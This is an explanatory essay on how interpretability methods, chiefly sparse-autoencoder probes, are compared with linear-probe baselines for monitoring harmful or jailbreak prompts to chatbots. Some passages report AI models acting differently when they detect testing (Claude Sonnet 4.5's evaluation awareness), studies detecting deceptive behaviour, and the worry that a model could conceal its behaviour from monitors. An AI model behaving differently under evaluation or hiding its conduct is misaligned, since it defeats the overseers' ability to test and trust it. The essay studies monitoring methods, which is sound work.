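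They doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the ordinary texts that a linear probe scored highest. The SAE's advantage may therefore be convenience, which is still useful. One can get this benefit without an SAE for the model one wants to monitor, because the flaw is in the data. Someone could find it with an SAE for a small model and then train a classifier on a larger one.

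### When the baseline is already near the maximum

An AUC of 0.999 leaves at most 0.001 to gain, so no SAE probe could have won convincingly on this test. If half of the 3,850 OOD examples were harmful, there were 1,925 of each kind. Ranking two harmful prompts below every harmless one, with no other mistakes, would then lower the probe's AUC by 2/1,925, or slightly more than 0.001. The whole remaining gap could therefore come from two prompts, and those two might be mislabeled.

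The result still shows that the model's activations contain the information needed for this task and that a linear probe can extract it with little compute. Someone building this particular classifier would not need an SAE. The test could also clearly reveal poor performance by SAE probes, so their shortfall is evidence that they missed something a simple method could use.

But the ceiling meant that an SAE probe could only tie or lose. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that are difficult for linear probes. Smith and colleagues would have found a near-tie encouraging if the SAE probe had differed from the linear probe in some non-trivial way. Two classifiers that make different mistakes can be useful together even if neither is better alone.

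A classifier can also have a high AUC without solving the practical problem. Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches all 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The classifier could have an AUC of 0.999 and still produce about 1,000 false alarms, or ten for each harmful request. Counting false alarms at a fixed detection rate could show a useful difference between two methods with nearly the same AUC.

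Researchers can also restore room for improvement by using fewer labels or less familiar test data, but they can't easily know in advance how much difficulty to add. Smith and colleagues deliberately made the generalisation difficult and were surprised by how well the linear probe performed.

### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

After the study, Smith and colleagues became less confident in their original prediction and doubted that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data.

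They distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples. A spurious correlation, such as the question marks, also holds for new examples from the same source but fails elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. Both methods classified new examples from the same source almost perfectly, so noise cannot explain the difference between them. The SAE probes must have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal.

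Using a small number of latents protects a probe against spurious patterns only if the concept is a simple combination of a few other concepts, the SAE has latents for those concepts, and it lacks equally good latents for the spurious patterns. For example, if question marks predict the label, a sparse probe will select an easily interpreted question-mark latent.

An invented example shows how a perfect SAE could lose. Suppose the model represents each kind of harm, such as fraud or poisoning, by its own direction of length 1, and any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The directions for harmless topics are perpendicular to all of them. The perfect SAE has one latent for each kind of harm, which is active only when that kind is present. The training data cover 20 kinds of harm, and the test data contain a new kind.

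An SAE probe built on the 20 familiar latents gives the new kind of harm a score of 0, the same as a harmless prompt, even though every latent is correct. A linear probe whose weights are the sum of the 20 familiar directions gives a familiar kind of harm a score of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 and the new kind a score of 20 × 0.3 = 6. The linear probe does better because it uses what the directions have in common, so it can detect the new kind despite being built without it.

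A perfect SAE should have a separate latent for harm in general only if the model treats it as a separate concept, and nobody knows whether it does. Smith and colleagues say that harmful intent may not be a simple function of the model's basic concepts, or that their SAEs may not have been good enough. They argue that in either case the result counts against SAEs as a practical tool. People want to detect things like harmful intent, and a method that does not isolate such concepts is less useful to them, even if it describes the model faithfully.

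A broader version of the objection is that supervised classification was never the main purpose of SAEs. Someone who can already label harmful requests can train a probe, whereas an SAE might reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Poor results at probing therefore don't show that SAEs are poor at discovery, and the question-mark latent is a small example of a discovery. Discovery can also be tested in practice, because experimenters can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure whether investigators find it.

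### The dispute over proxy tasks

Detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 has some value in itself, but safety researchers also care about it as a proxy task. They can measure performance on it today, and they hope success indicates progress towards a goal they cannot yet test, such as recognising dangerous intentions in a much more capable model.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for organising research around practical tasks in December 2025. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach pragmatic interpretability and contrasts it with ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer models completely. Pragmatic researchers do not think they need a full explanation of a model to make it safer, and they will use any method that works, including one that never looks inside the model.

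For example, Barez and colleagues describe how researchers dealt with evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested, which made its safety tests hard to interpret. The researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness, then examined how the model behaved without it. They were able to do this without explaining the whole mechanism.

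Trying the simplest methods first follows from the same attitude. A prompt takes minutes to write, and a linear probe is quick to train once someone has labels. If either solves the problem, the researchers can stop; otherwise, the scores show how much a more elaborate method could improve on them. In the harmful-intent task, a linear probe is enough to reveal the ceiling before anyone trains a new SAE.

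Critics worry that a proxy will stop being a good measure once researchers optimise for it, as Goodhart's law suggests. If the researchers had kept the original prompts in the harmful-intent data, for example, and chosen whichever SAE scored best on familiar test data, they might have selected SAEs for detecting question marks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly warns that pragmatism without discipline can lead people to claim success on easy proxies and avoid harder questions about generalisation.

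The danger is greatest when people tune a method repeatedly on the same task, and smaller when they use the task once to check a method they have already developed. Researchers can also hold back some kinds of data, as Smith and colleagues did with two jailbreaks, and replace a task when success on it would no longer convince them that they were closer to the goal. These precautions reduce the problem but cannot remove it, because nobody can check a proxy directly against models that do not exist yet. Internal scores are also proxies, and usually more distant ones, so this problem is not a reason to return to them.

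Another objection is that understanding may become useful much later, in ways nobody can predict. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant. In interpretability, researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue patterns from earlier in the text. This discovery later helped others design better state space models, which are a different type of model. A test of whether induction heads improved some existing classifier would not have detected this benefit.

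Potts chose historical examples from fields that eventually succeeded, which weakens them as evidence. Estimating how often such patience is rewarded would also require counting the dismissed fields that never became useful. Potts still wants researchers to analyse problems that matter and to achieve "more concrete wins" in improving models, so he is not excusing interpretability from practical tests. In August 2025 he wrote that he still could not point to a success story in AI safety.

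Supporters of ambitious interpretability also argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures. A steering vector that suppresses evaluation awareness in today's tests guarantees nothing about a model that conceals its behaviour in another way. Barez and colleagues therefore rate the ambitious approach as more robust to deception, although slower and harder to scale. These ratings are their judgement, not experimental results. The advantage in robustness is still hypothetical because no one fully understands a large model.

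Research that aims at understanding can still be tested. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a neuron that influences whether a translation into Spanish uses the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell whether the neuron detects doctors or men. If it detects doctors, that would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. The two interpretations predict different results on sentences about male nurses and female doctors, so testing the neuron on such sentences could show either interpretation to be false.

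A prediction of this kind can serve as a practical task. For example, a researcher who claims to understand the neuron could predict which sentences the model will translate with the wrong gender, and compete against someone who has seen only the model's previous translations. That would test the researcher's understanding without requiring it to improve a classifier. For exploratory work, this seems fairer than requiring a method to beat a linear probe at classification. If people promote a method as a tool for monitoring or control, however, it is fair to compare it directly with the tools already in use.

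### The actionability checklist

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn the practical view into advice for researchers. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions towards goals outside interpretability, and they assess how concrete the proposed action is and how well the researchers have validated it. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both criteria.

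Their checklist has six steps:

1. Choose a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Decide who would act on the findings, such as developers, doctors or regulators.
3. State which decisions or interventions the findings make possible.
4. Carry out the proposed action and measure its effect.
5. Test it in realistic settings, with large models and data that are not synthetic.
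6. Judge success by whether the method beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, works across models and other variations, leaves unrelated capabilities intact, and gives explanations that its audience can use.

The demand for standard baselines responds to what Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another. Orgad and colleagues would ask, for instance, whether steering with an SAE improves a model's refusals more than a well-written prompt or a small LoRA adapter does.

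The harmful-intent study follows most of this advice. It has a clear problem, an obvious audience in the companies that monitor chatbots, and a strong baseline. The linear probe turned out to be the actionable method, and Smith and colleagues expect that companies could already use such probes to monitor chatbots cheaply. The evidence on generalisation is weaker because the reported results come mainly from one layer of one model.

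The checklist has no step for checking how much room the baseline leaves for improvement, or for reporting how many tasks the researchers tried before finding one where their method worked, though both can change what a result means. Orgad and colleagues do not intend the checklist as an entry requirement for all research. They agree with David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work, that nobody yet knows which techniques will become useful, but they think the field would have more impact if it kept track of usefulness.

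### What one win, one loss and a run of losses justify

A simplified calculation shows how much a single result should change someone's mind. Suppose SAEs are either broadly useful, in which case they win on half of the tasks where researchers have a good reason to expect it, or narrowly useful, in which case they win on a tenth. Someone who considers both equally likely at the start can update with Bayes' rule:

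P(broad | result) = P(result | broad) / (P(result | broad) + P(result | narrow))

| Result | Probability if broadly useful | Probability if narrowly useful | Probability of "broadly useful" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss | 0.50 | 0.90 | 36% |
| One win on a task chosen in advance | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% |
| At least one win in ten attempts | 0.999 | 0.65 | 61% |
| Five losses out of five | 0.03 | 0.59 | 5% |

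The starting numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. One loss is weak evidence against a method, because even a broadly useful method often loses. It does justify using the winning method for that task and dropping the argument that predicted a different result. Smith and colleagues found their own loss disheartening, but it was not enough on its own to make them change direction.

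A single win is stronger evidence if the researchers chose the task in advance and used strong baselines. It is much weaker evidence if they tried ten tasks and published only the one that worked. Even a genuine win may apply only to similar tasks. Lee and colleagues cite Sieve as a success for interpretability. Sieve is a set of SAEs that improved a model's performance on coding problems involving regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider applications of this kind niche, because SAEs can probably capture such simple concepts easily. The Sieve result shows that SAEs can help with a real problem, but it is little evidence that they would help with something as vague as harmful intent.

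A run of losses can justify moving money and people elsewhere. The calculation treats the five losses as independent, but real losses often aren't. If five teams use the same poorly trained SAEs, all five losses may come from the same defect. A run is more informative when the tasks and the SAEs differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table showing how each method performs on each real task, which researchers could use to learn what kinds of task suit a method. A few results on similar tasks would fill in only a small part of that table.

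The losses that influenced Smith and colleagues were fairly varied. Besides their own study, they cite other teams' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and an Apollo Research study in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did find a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology for SAE probes that combined information from all tokens. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found on other tasks that such probes do not systematically beat probes with attention pooling. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat the baselines.

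Smith and colleagues responded by giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. The evidence supports that change but not abandoning SAEs, because it came mostly from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, suppress or strengthen. It tells us much less about whether SAEs help find unexpected problems, and Smith and colleagues still recommend them for exploring puzzling failures in models. They also warn that it is hard to distinguish a fundamental limit of SAEs from a defect that a later design might fix. Even so, a few successes would not automatically justify the old level of investment, because the benefits would also have to justify the resources needed to develop and train the SAEs.

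## How weak baselines create apparent gains

One of the tasks in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues is to recognise hate speech. Logistic regression on the last token's activation reached an AUC of 0.722, and an SAE probe that used all the tokens reached 0.788. That looks like a gain of 0.066 for SAEs. But a better probe on the raw activations, which also used all the tokens, reached 0.812. The apparent gain is the sum of two differences:

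method − weak baseline = (method − strong baseline) + (strong baseline − weak baseline)

0.066 = −0.024 + 0.090

The 0.090 is the gap between the weak baseline and a stronger one that someone could have built from the same activations. This gap has nothing to do with SAEs, but here it is large enough that the SAEs beat the weak baseline while losing to the stronger one.

### Causes of weak baselines

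A baseline can be weak for several reasons, and they often occur together:

- It receives less input. If the method uses every token and the baseline only the last, the method may win because the evidence was in the middle of the text.
- It receives the same input in an unsuitable form. An operation that works well on SAE latents can destroy information in raw activations.
- Researchers tune it less. If they try many settings for the method and one for the baseline, the benefit of tuning appears as a benefit of the method.
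- It receives less supervision. Labels are the obvious kind, but a person's judgement about which patterns matter is supervision too.
- Researchers leave out a whole class of simple methods, such as prompts in a study of steering. In three news-classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single latent reached an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text. Counting words might have worked as well.
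- Researchers report a discovery made with the method and never check whether a simpler tool would have led them to it.

In an online exchange about the negative results from Google DeepMind, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks gave examples of simple methods that people tried late. One concerns SHIFT, the technique behind SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, in which a classifier predicts professions from biographies. With SHIFT, a person reads descriptions of the latents to decide which ones to delete, so the method doesn't need biographies labelled by gender. A fair baseline may also use the knowledge that gender should not matter, but not gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the biographies meets this condition and works well.

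Marks thinks such a result should make people less impressed by the SAE's success, because the task was easier than they thought. He thinks it should also make them consider that interpretability as a whole may be less necessary, if the simple method does not look inside the model. He still expects SHIFT to be useful for biases that nobody can remove by deleting words, but the biographies no longer provide much evidence for that.

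### From one token to all tokens

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic on classifying prompts about biological weapons as harmful or harmless (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They trained logistic regression on synthetic prompts and tested it on several other synthetic sets and one called "human".

The SAE probes and the raw-activation baseline both used max-pooling to combine the tokens of a prompt. This means taking the highest value that each latent, or each entry of the raw activation, reached anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the SAE probes did about as well as the raw-activation probes or slightly better on the synthetic sets, and slightly worse on the "human" set.

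Max-pooling makes sense for latents. If a latent represents a concept, its highest value shows how strongly the concept appeared at any point in the text. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no such meaning, because the model represents concepts as directions that involve many entries. Suppose a concept is present to the extent that the first of two entries exceeds the second:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Concept at tokens 1 and 2 | Max-pooled activation |
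|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | 4, −4 | (5, 5) |
| Text B | (5, 5) | (1, 1) | 0, 0 | (5, 5) |

Suppose only text A contains a concept, but texts A and B have identical raw activations after max-pooling. No probe on the pooled activations can separate them, whereas a latent for the concept would have a maximum of 4 on text A and 0 on text B. Real activations have thousands of entries, so pooling them loses less information than in this example. Bricken and colleagues found that max-pooling beat using the last token on the synthetic datasets, even for raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, report that max-pooling raw activations works poorly.

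Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, but did not try it. Kantamneni and colleagues did so for raw activations. Their probe learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v)

where xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v measures the property itself. The weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1. For a text of three tokens, with q = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the calculation is:

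| Token | Activation x | x·q | exp(x·q) | Weight a | x·v | a(x·v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 2 | 1.688 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | −1 | −0.114 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | −1 | −0.042 |

The score is 1.53. Applying the same v to the last token alone gives −1, and averaging over the three tokens gives 0, so both methods would miss the evidence at token 1.

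Averaging is a special case of this probe, since q = 0 gives every token the same weight. If q is a very large multiple of v, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest x·v, and the score approaches the maximum of x·v over the text. The probe can therefore approximate what max-pooling does for a latent, because it measures a whole direction at each token before combining the tokens.

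Kantamneni and colleagues compared the options using SAE probes with 128 latents:

| SAE probes | Raw-activation baselines | Share of datasets where SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the bottom row, each side used the version with the better validation score. The paper reports 60 datasets, but its detailed results list 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Pooling appeared to give SAE probes eight more wins, but five of them disappeared against a better baseline. The remaining gain of three datasets is too small to show much about where pooled SAE probes have a real advantage.

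The following table gives the results for individual tasks. The SAE column shows the best test score of any pooled SAE probe, which slightly favours the SAEs.

| Task | Raw activations, last token | Best pooled SAE probe | Raw activations, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is this medical text about a digestive disease? | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
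| Does one sentence neither imply nor contradict another? | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

On the first two tasks, attention pooling removed the SAE's advantage. On the medical task, the SAE probe stayed ahead, but another baseline using 20 principal components from each token nearly matched it, at 0.677. On the final task, using only the last token gave the best result. A strong baseline therefore needs to be able to use either all the tokens or only some of them.

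None of this proves that a weak baseline caused Anthropic's original result. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's dataset, which may be one of the few on which SAE probes really are better. Bricken and colleagues also found a larger gap on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as base64, where the AUC was 0.96 for the SAE probe and 0.90 for raw activations. Testing an attention-pooled baseline on the same prompts would show whether that advantage is real.

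### Several advantages at once

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim for SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens and binarised the sum (1 if it was above 1, otherwise 0). They then trained logistic regression on all the latents at once.

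The classifiers' scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks for that class that are correct with the share of the class's examples that it finds. On the multilingual toxicity task, across various amounts of training data, the SAE classifiers scored 0.85–0.90 and the probes on raw activations scored 0.80–0.85.

Gallifant and colleagues' SAE classifiers used activations from the whole text, but neither baseline did. The raw-activation probes used only the last token. The other baseline, TF-IDF, covered the whole text but used no activations; it gives a word a high value if the word is frequent in the text and rare in other texts. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the gain came from the SAE or from the additional tokens. The researchers also excluded fine-tuned models because they wanted to compare interpretable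 classifiers. That is reasonable for their purpose, but someone who only wants to block toxic text would need a comparison with fine-tuned models.

The SAE classifiers were also tried in more versions than the last-token probe. For each model, they could use three layers, two widths, three ways of selecting latents at each token, and binarised or original values, giving 36 combinations. The probe varied only by layer, giving three. If all versions were equally good, and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 36 would on average score 0.042 above its true level, and the best of three 0.017 above. Scores from the same test data are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it still matters for claims about peak performance. In one comparison, Gallifant and colleagues preferred the full set of latents for its highest scores, although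 probes on a few selected latents had a better average and varied less.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether binarising the latents explained why their results conflicted with those of Gallifant and colleagues. When they repeated their multi-token experiment with the same threshold of 1, the SAE probes got worse. But they binarised the maximum over the tokens, while Gallifant and colleagues binarised the sum. A latent with a value of 0.3 on each of five tokens has a sum of 1.5, which becomes 1, but a maximum of 0.3, which becomes 0. Kantamneni and colleagues also used 128 latents instead of all of them. Their result makes it less likely that binarising is a general improvement, but they did not reproduce Gallifant and colleagues' method.

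Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and suggest that differences in the tasks and in how latents were selected may explain it. An attention-pooled probe on their toxicity data would test the most obvious alternative explanation, but neither paper includes one.

### Discoveries that did not need an SAE

Readers expect a baseline when a result is a score, but are less likely to ask for one when it is a discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues twice thought an SAE had revealed a dataset flaw that other tools would miss, but both times logistic regression also revealed the flaw.

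CoLA is a well-known collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from an SAE with a million latents was active on ungrammatical text and classified the sentences with an AUC of 0.76. The researchers looked at sentences labelled grammatical where the latent was active, and many of the labels seemed wrong. One such sentence was "An example of these substances be tobacco."

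To find these errors with logistic regression, one can train a probe on the CoLA labels and sort the sentences labelled grammatical by the probability it assigns to "ungrammatical". The tobacco sentence was in the top five for both the latent and the probe. The probe can find errors in its own training labels because a mislabelled sentence resembles many correctly labelled ungrammatical sentences, and a simple classifier cannot fit every exception.

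Kantamneni and colleagues then asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as the clean label. The vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. When CoLA's creators had native speakers check the labels, they disagreed with only 13%, so some of the supposed errors may be mistakes by the language models.

The single latent did better in one respect. On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, it agreed with the vote more often than an SAE probe with 128 latents did, and considerably more often than logistic regression. But on all the test sentences together, the three classifiers and the original labels were about equally accurate. An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 250 of 1,000 sentences have wrong labels:

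| Classifier | Correct on the 250 mislabelled sentences | Correct on the other 750 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0 | 750 | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 50 | 700 | 75% |
| Single latent | 150 | 600 | 75% |

The latent corrects more wrong labels, but it also contradicts more right ones. Part of its advantage is automatic, because a classifier that fits the original labels less closely disagrees with them more often, and even random guessing would correct half of the 250 wrong labels. In this example, someone checking every sentence where the classifier contradicts the label would find 150 wrong labels in 300 sentences with the latent and 50 in 100 with logistic regression. The latent finds more wrong labels, but the person has to read three times as many sentences. A fairer comparison would have the person read the same number of sentences from the top of each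 classifier's list and count the wrong labels.

The other discovery was in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, although it was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation. The classifiers were using the last token, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A language model had described the latent as detecting statistical data and measurements, so the description alone would not have revealed the problem.

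To reach the same conclusion without an SAE, the researchers applied the logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and averaged its score for each distinct token. Most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a quotation mark. The letter Q and the marker for the start of a text also ranked high, so a person still had to recognise the pattern in the list.

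In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the study's two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, write that they had believed only SAEs could find such patterns until Neel Nanda suggested this check. They still found the SAE considerably easier to use, because a public website already provided descriptions and examples for its latents. They expect the check to fail when the misleading pattern is only the second or third most important one, because logistic regression produces one direction that mixes all the patterns, while an SAE can list them separately. This advantage is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it.

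Bricken and colleagues included a baseline for a discovery of this kind. They found a latent that was active on formatting instructions for academic texts, and their classifiers wrongly treated these instructions as a sign of harmlessness. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe classified almost all of the prompts as harmless. As a baseline, they searched for texts with high values in the raw-activation entries that had the largest probe weights. They found phrases that thanked the reader, which were much less effective at causing this misclassification.

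That baseline has the same flaw as max-pooling, because it treats single entries as if they had a meaning. A stronger baseline would score many candidate phrases with the whole probe and keep those that most reduced the probe's estimate of harm. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the latent exposed a real weakness in both classifiers, but not that finding the weakness required an SAE.

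### Describing activations in words

Weak baselines also affect tests of other interpretability methods. In activation verbalisation, one language model receives an activation from another, the target model, and describes it in words. If the description is correct, the method seems to have extracted information from inside the target.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compares activation verbalisation, in which one model describes a target model's activations in words, with approaches that have no access to the target's internals. These approaches also performed strongly on a task that researchers commonly use to evaluate verbalisation. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target's. For example, if a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and the describing model is asked which city the prompt concerns,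 it can answer "Paris" from the tower's name alone.

A better test uses facts that the target model has learned and the describing model has not. In controlled tests where the two models had learned different facts, the describing model sometimes failed to output what the target had learned. The paper calls verbalisation potentially promising despite this result. But a model given only the prompt is a necessary baseline. If it does well, the task cannot show whether the activation contributed anything.

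### When the new method receives less care

Researchers can also make the opposite error and reject a useful method because they applied it badly. Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes worked better when the prompts used the same human and assistant markers as the data used to train the language model and the SAE. A tester who did not know this could easily underestimate SAEs.

A reader of the post by Subhash and Josh objected that their study used the same layer for every task, the one where the baselines did best on average. The model might represent some concepts clearly only at another layer. That would hurt a probe that uses only a few latents more than a baseline, which can combine many weak signals. The reader proposed letting every method choose among several layers. Someone who replied agreed that the fixed layer favoured ordinary probes somewhat but expected little difference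 in the results.

The pooling comparison has a similar imbalance. Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baseline attention pooling, a learned way of weighting tokens, while the pooled SAE probes used a fixed rule. Attention pooling might also have helped the SAE probes, so the 8.7% figure could be too low.

Marks's more basic objection is that training a probe on a few latents ignores the main advantage of having latents that people can understand. In his view, a fairer test would let a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones the classifier may use. The baseline would then need human judgement too. For instance, the same person could spend the same amount of time cleaning the training data.

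Even careful researchers can bias a comparison by when they stop. Subhash and Josh wanted SAEs to win, and they report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they worked hard on a better baseline. They were right to look for better baselines. But if researchers always stop once the baseline is ahead, the baseline always gets the last improvement, and improving the SAE method might reverse the result again.

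### Checking for equal treatment

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that researchers should put as much effort into optimising baselines as into the methods they are testing. Bricken and colleagues used exactly the same pooling for both methods they compared, but this still put raw activations at a disadvantage. Each method should therefore get the same resources, but the processing can differ to suit each one.

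*Pando* (2026), a benchmark of interpretability methods, limits how much unequal care can affect comparisons between methods and baselines. A language model sees another model's answers to ten inputs and tries to work out the rule behind them. Depending on the method under test, it also receives an interpretability tool's output for the same inputs. One baseline gets no tool. The language model, prompts and inputs stay the same throughout. The benchmark also marks any method that assumes the rule is a decision tree, because this is extra information. A shared prompt may still suit some tools better than others, so the design does not guarantee equal care.

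For other studies, a reader can check five things:

1. Inputs. Both sides should have access to the same text, tokens and layers. If the method uses activations from the whole prompt, at least one baseline should do so too.
2. Labels and other data. Both sides should have the same labelled examples and the same help from people. Unlabelled data count as well. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the results on every test set except the "human" one, so a gain from such an SAE may depend on having suitable text.
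3. Compute. The cost of training an SAE belongs in the comparison unless a suitable one is already available. Storing activations for all the tokens can be expensive, since a prompt of 1,024 tokens needs 1,024 times as much space as its last token. But a pooled SAE probe also needs the activation at every token, so this cost does not justify a last-token baseline.
4. Settings. Researchers should count every version they tried, including those they discarded. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five baseline methods with ten settings each. Their six main SAE probes, with three widths and two values of k, also had ten settings each. That makes 50 versions against 60, which is close to equal, although the SAE probes used only logistic regression.
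5. Researcher effort. This is the hardest to measure. Researchers can record how long they worked on each side, set the same time limit for both, and ask someone who prefers the rival method to improve it before they run the final test.

When a comparison can't be made exactly equal, it helps to report the result against more than one baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues published both the 19.6% and the 8.7% figures, so readers can see how much of the apparent gain depended on comparing pooled SAE probes with a single-token baseline.

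## Comparing a toolkit with and without the method

Comparing two methods shows which is better on average. But someone building a classifier usually has several methods already, can try them all on their own data, and wants to know whether another is worth adding. A method that usually loses can be worth adding if it wins clearly on a few tasks. Even the method with the best average can be useless if, on each task, at least one of the others beats it.

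In the following invented example, a practitioner has two baselines and considers adding method A or method B. The numbers are AUCs.

| Task | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Method A has the highest mean, but on each task one of the baselines reaches 0.90, so a practitioner who can pick the right baseline for each task never needs A. Adding Method B to the toolkit raises the best available score on task 4 by 0.06, an average gain of 0.015 over the four tasks, even though B has the lowest mean.

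The example assumes the practitioner knows which method is best for each task. In reality they have to guess from validation data, and a fair test should count the results when they guess wrong.

### The procedure

Kantamneni and colleagues designed such a test and called it the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. Let P be the set of baselines and P′ the same set plus the new method. For any set Q, let m(Q) be the member with the highest validation AUC. Then

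AUC_test(Q) = test AUC of m(Q)

gain = AUC_test(P′) − AUC_test(P)

For each dataset, the researchers do the following:

1. Divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test data.
2. Train every method in P′ with each of its settings, and keep the setting with the best validation AUC for each method.
3. Pick the method with the best validation AUC from P, then do the same for P′.
4. Score both picks on the test data and subtract.

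They then average the differences over all datasets. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, P contained logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training texts), XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) and a small neural network. P′ added logistic regression on SAE latents.

If the same method wins in both sets, the gain is zero. The average gain is therefore the share of datasets on which the new method is the pick, multiplied by its average gain on those datasets. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was the pick on 14 of 113 datasets. An improvement of 0.01 on each of them would have raised the overall average by only 0.0012. Reporting both factors is useful because a small average can hide a large gain on a few tasks.

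The gain also depends on what P already contains. Suppose two new methods each raise the AUC from 0.90 to 0.92 on the same tasks, and using both also gives 0.92. Each method then adds 0.02 to the AUC of the baselines alone, but nothing if the other is already in the toolkit. A gain near zero can therefore mean that a method is poor or that the toolkit already has something equally good. A practitioner can ignore the difference, but it matters to someone who wants to know what SAEs have learned.

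With very few training examples, several methods often rank the validation data perfectly, so the data can't separate them and the comparison needs a rule for breaking ties. Kantamneni and colleagues chose an SAE probe in these cases, preferring the smallest width and, within that width, the larger k. If the SAE probe is truly worse than the tied baseline, this rule lowers the toolkit's test score by the full difference at every tie. A rule that preferred baselines would hide any advantage of SAEs. Averaging the test scores of all the tied methods would favour neither side.

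### Choosing the best SAE by its test score

Training probes on many SAEs and reporting the one with the highest test AUC relies on a choice no practitioner can make, because the test data represent examples whose labels they don't have yet.

Suppose ten SAE probes all have a true AUC of 0.88, the baseline has 0.90, and each test score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 0.911, which is 0.031 above the true value. The best SAE probe then appears to beat the baseline by 0.011, although all ten are actually worse by 0.02. Choosing the probe by validation score instead of test score avoids this inflation.

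Subhash and Josh describe making this mistake on some very noisy datasets. SAE probes seemed to win when they compared the highest test AUCs. When they selected by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably tell whether the baseline or the SAE probe was better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

### Why an extra method can lower the score

Adding a method to a toolkit can make results worse, because the practitioner may not know when to ignore it.

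Suppose the baseline has a true AUC of a and the new method a − d. Their validation scores are a + e₁ and a − d + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The practitioner wrongly picks the new method when

e₂ − e₁ > d

The difference e₂ − e₁ has a standard deviation of s√2, so

P(wrong pick) = Φ(−d / (s√2))

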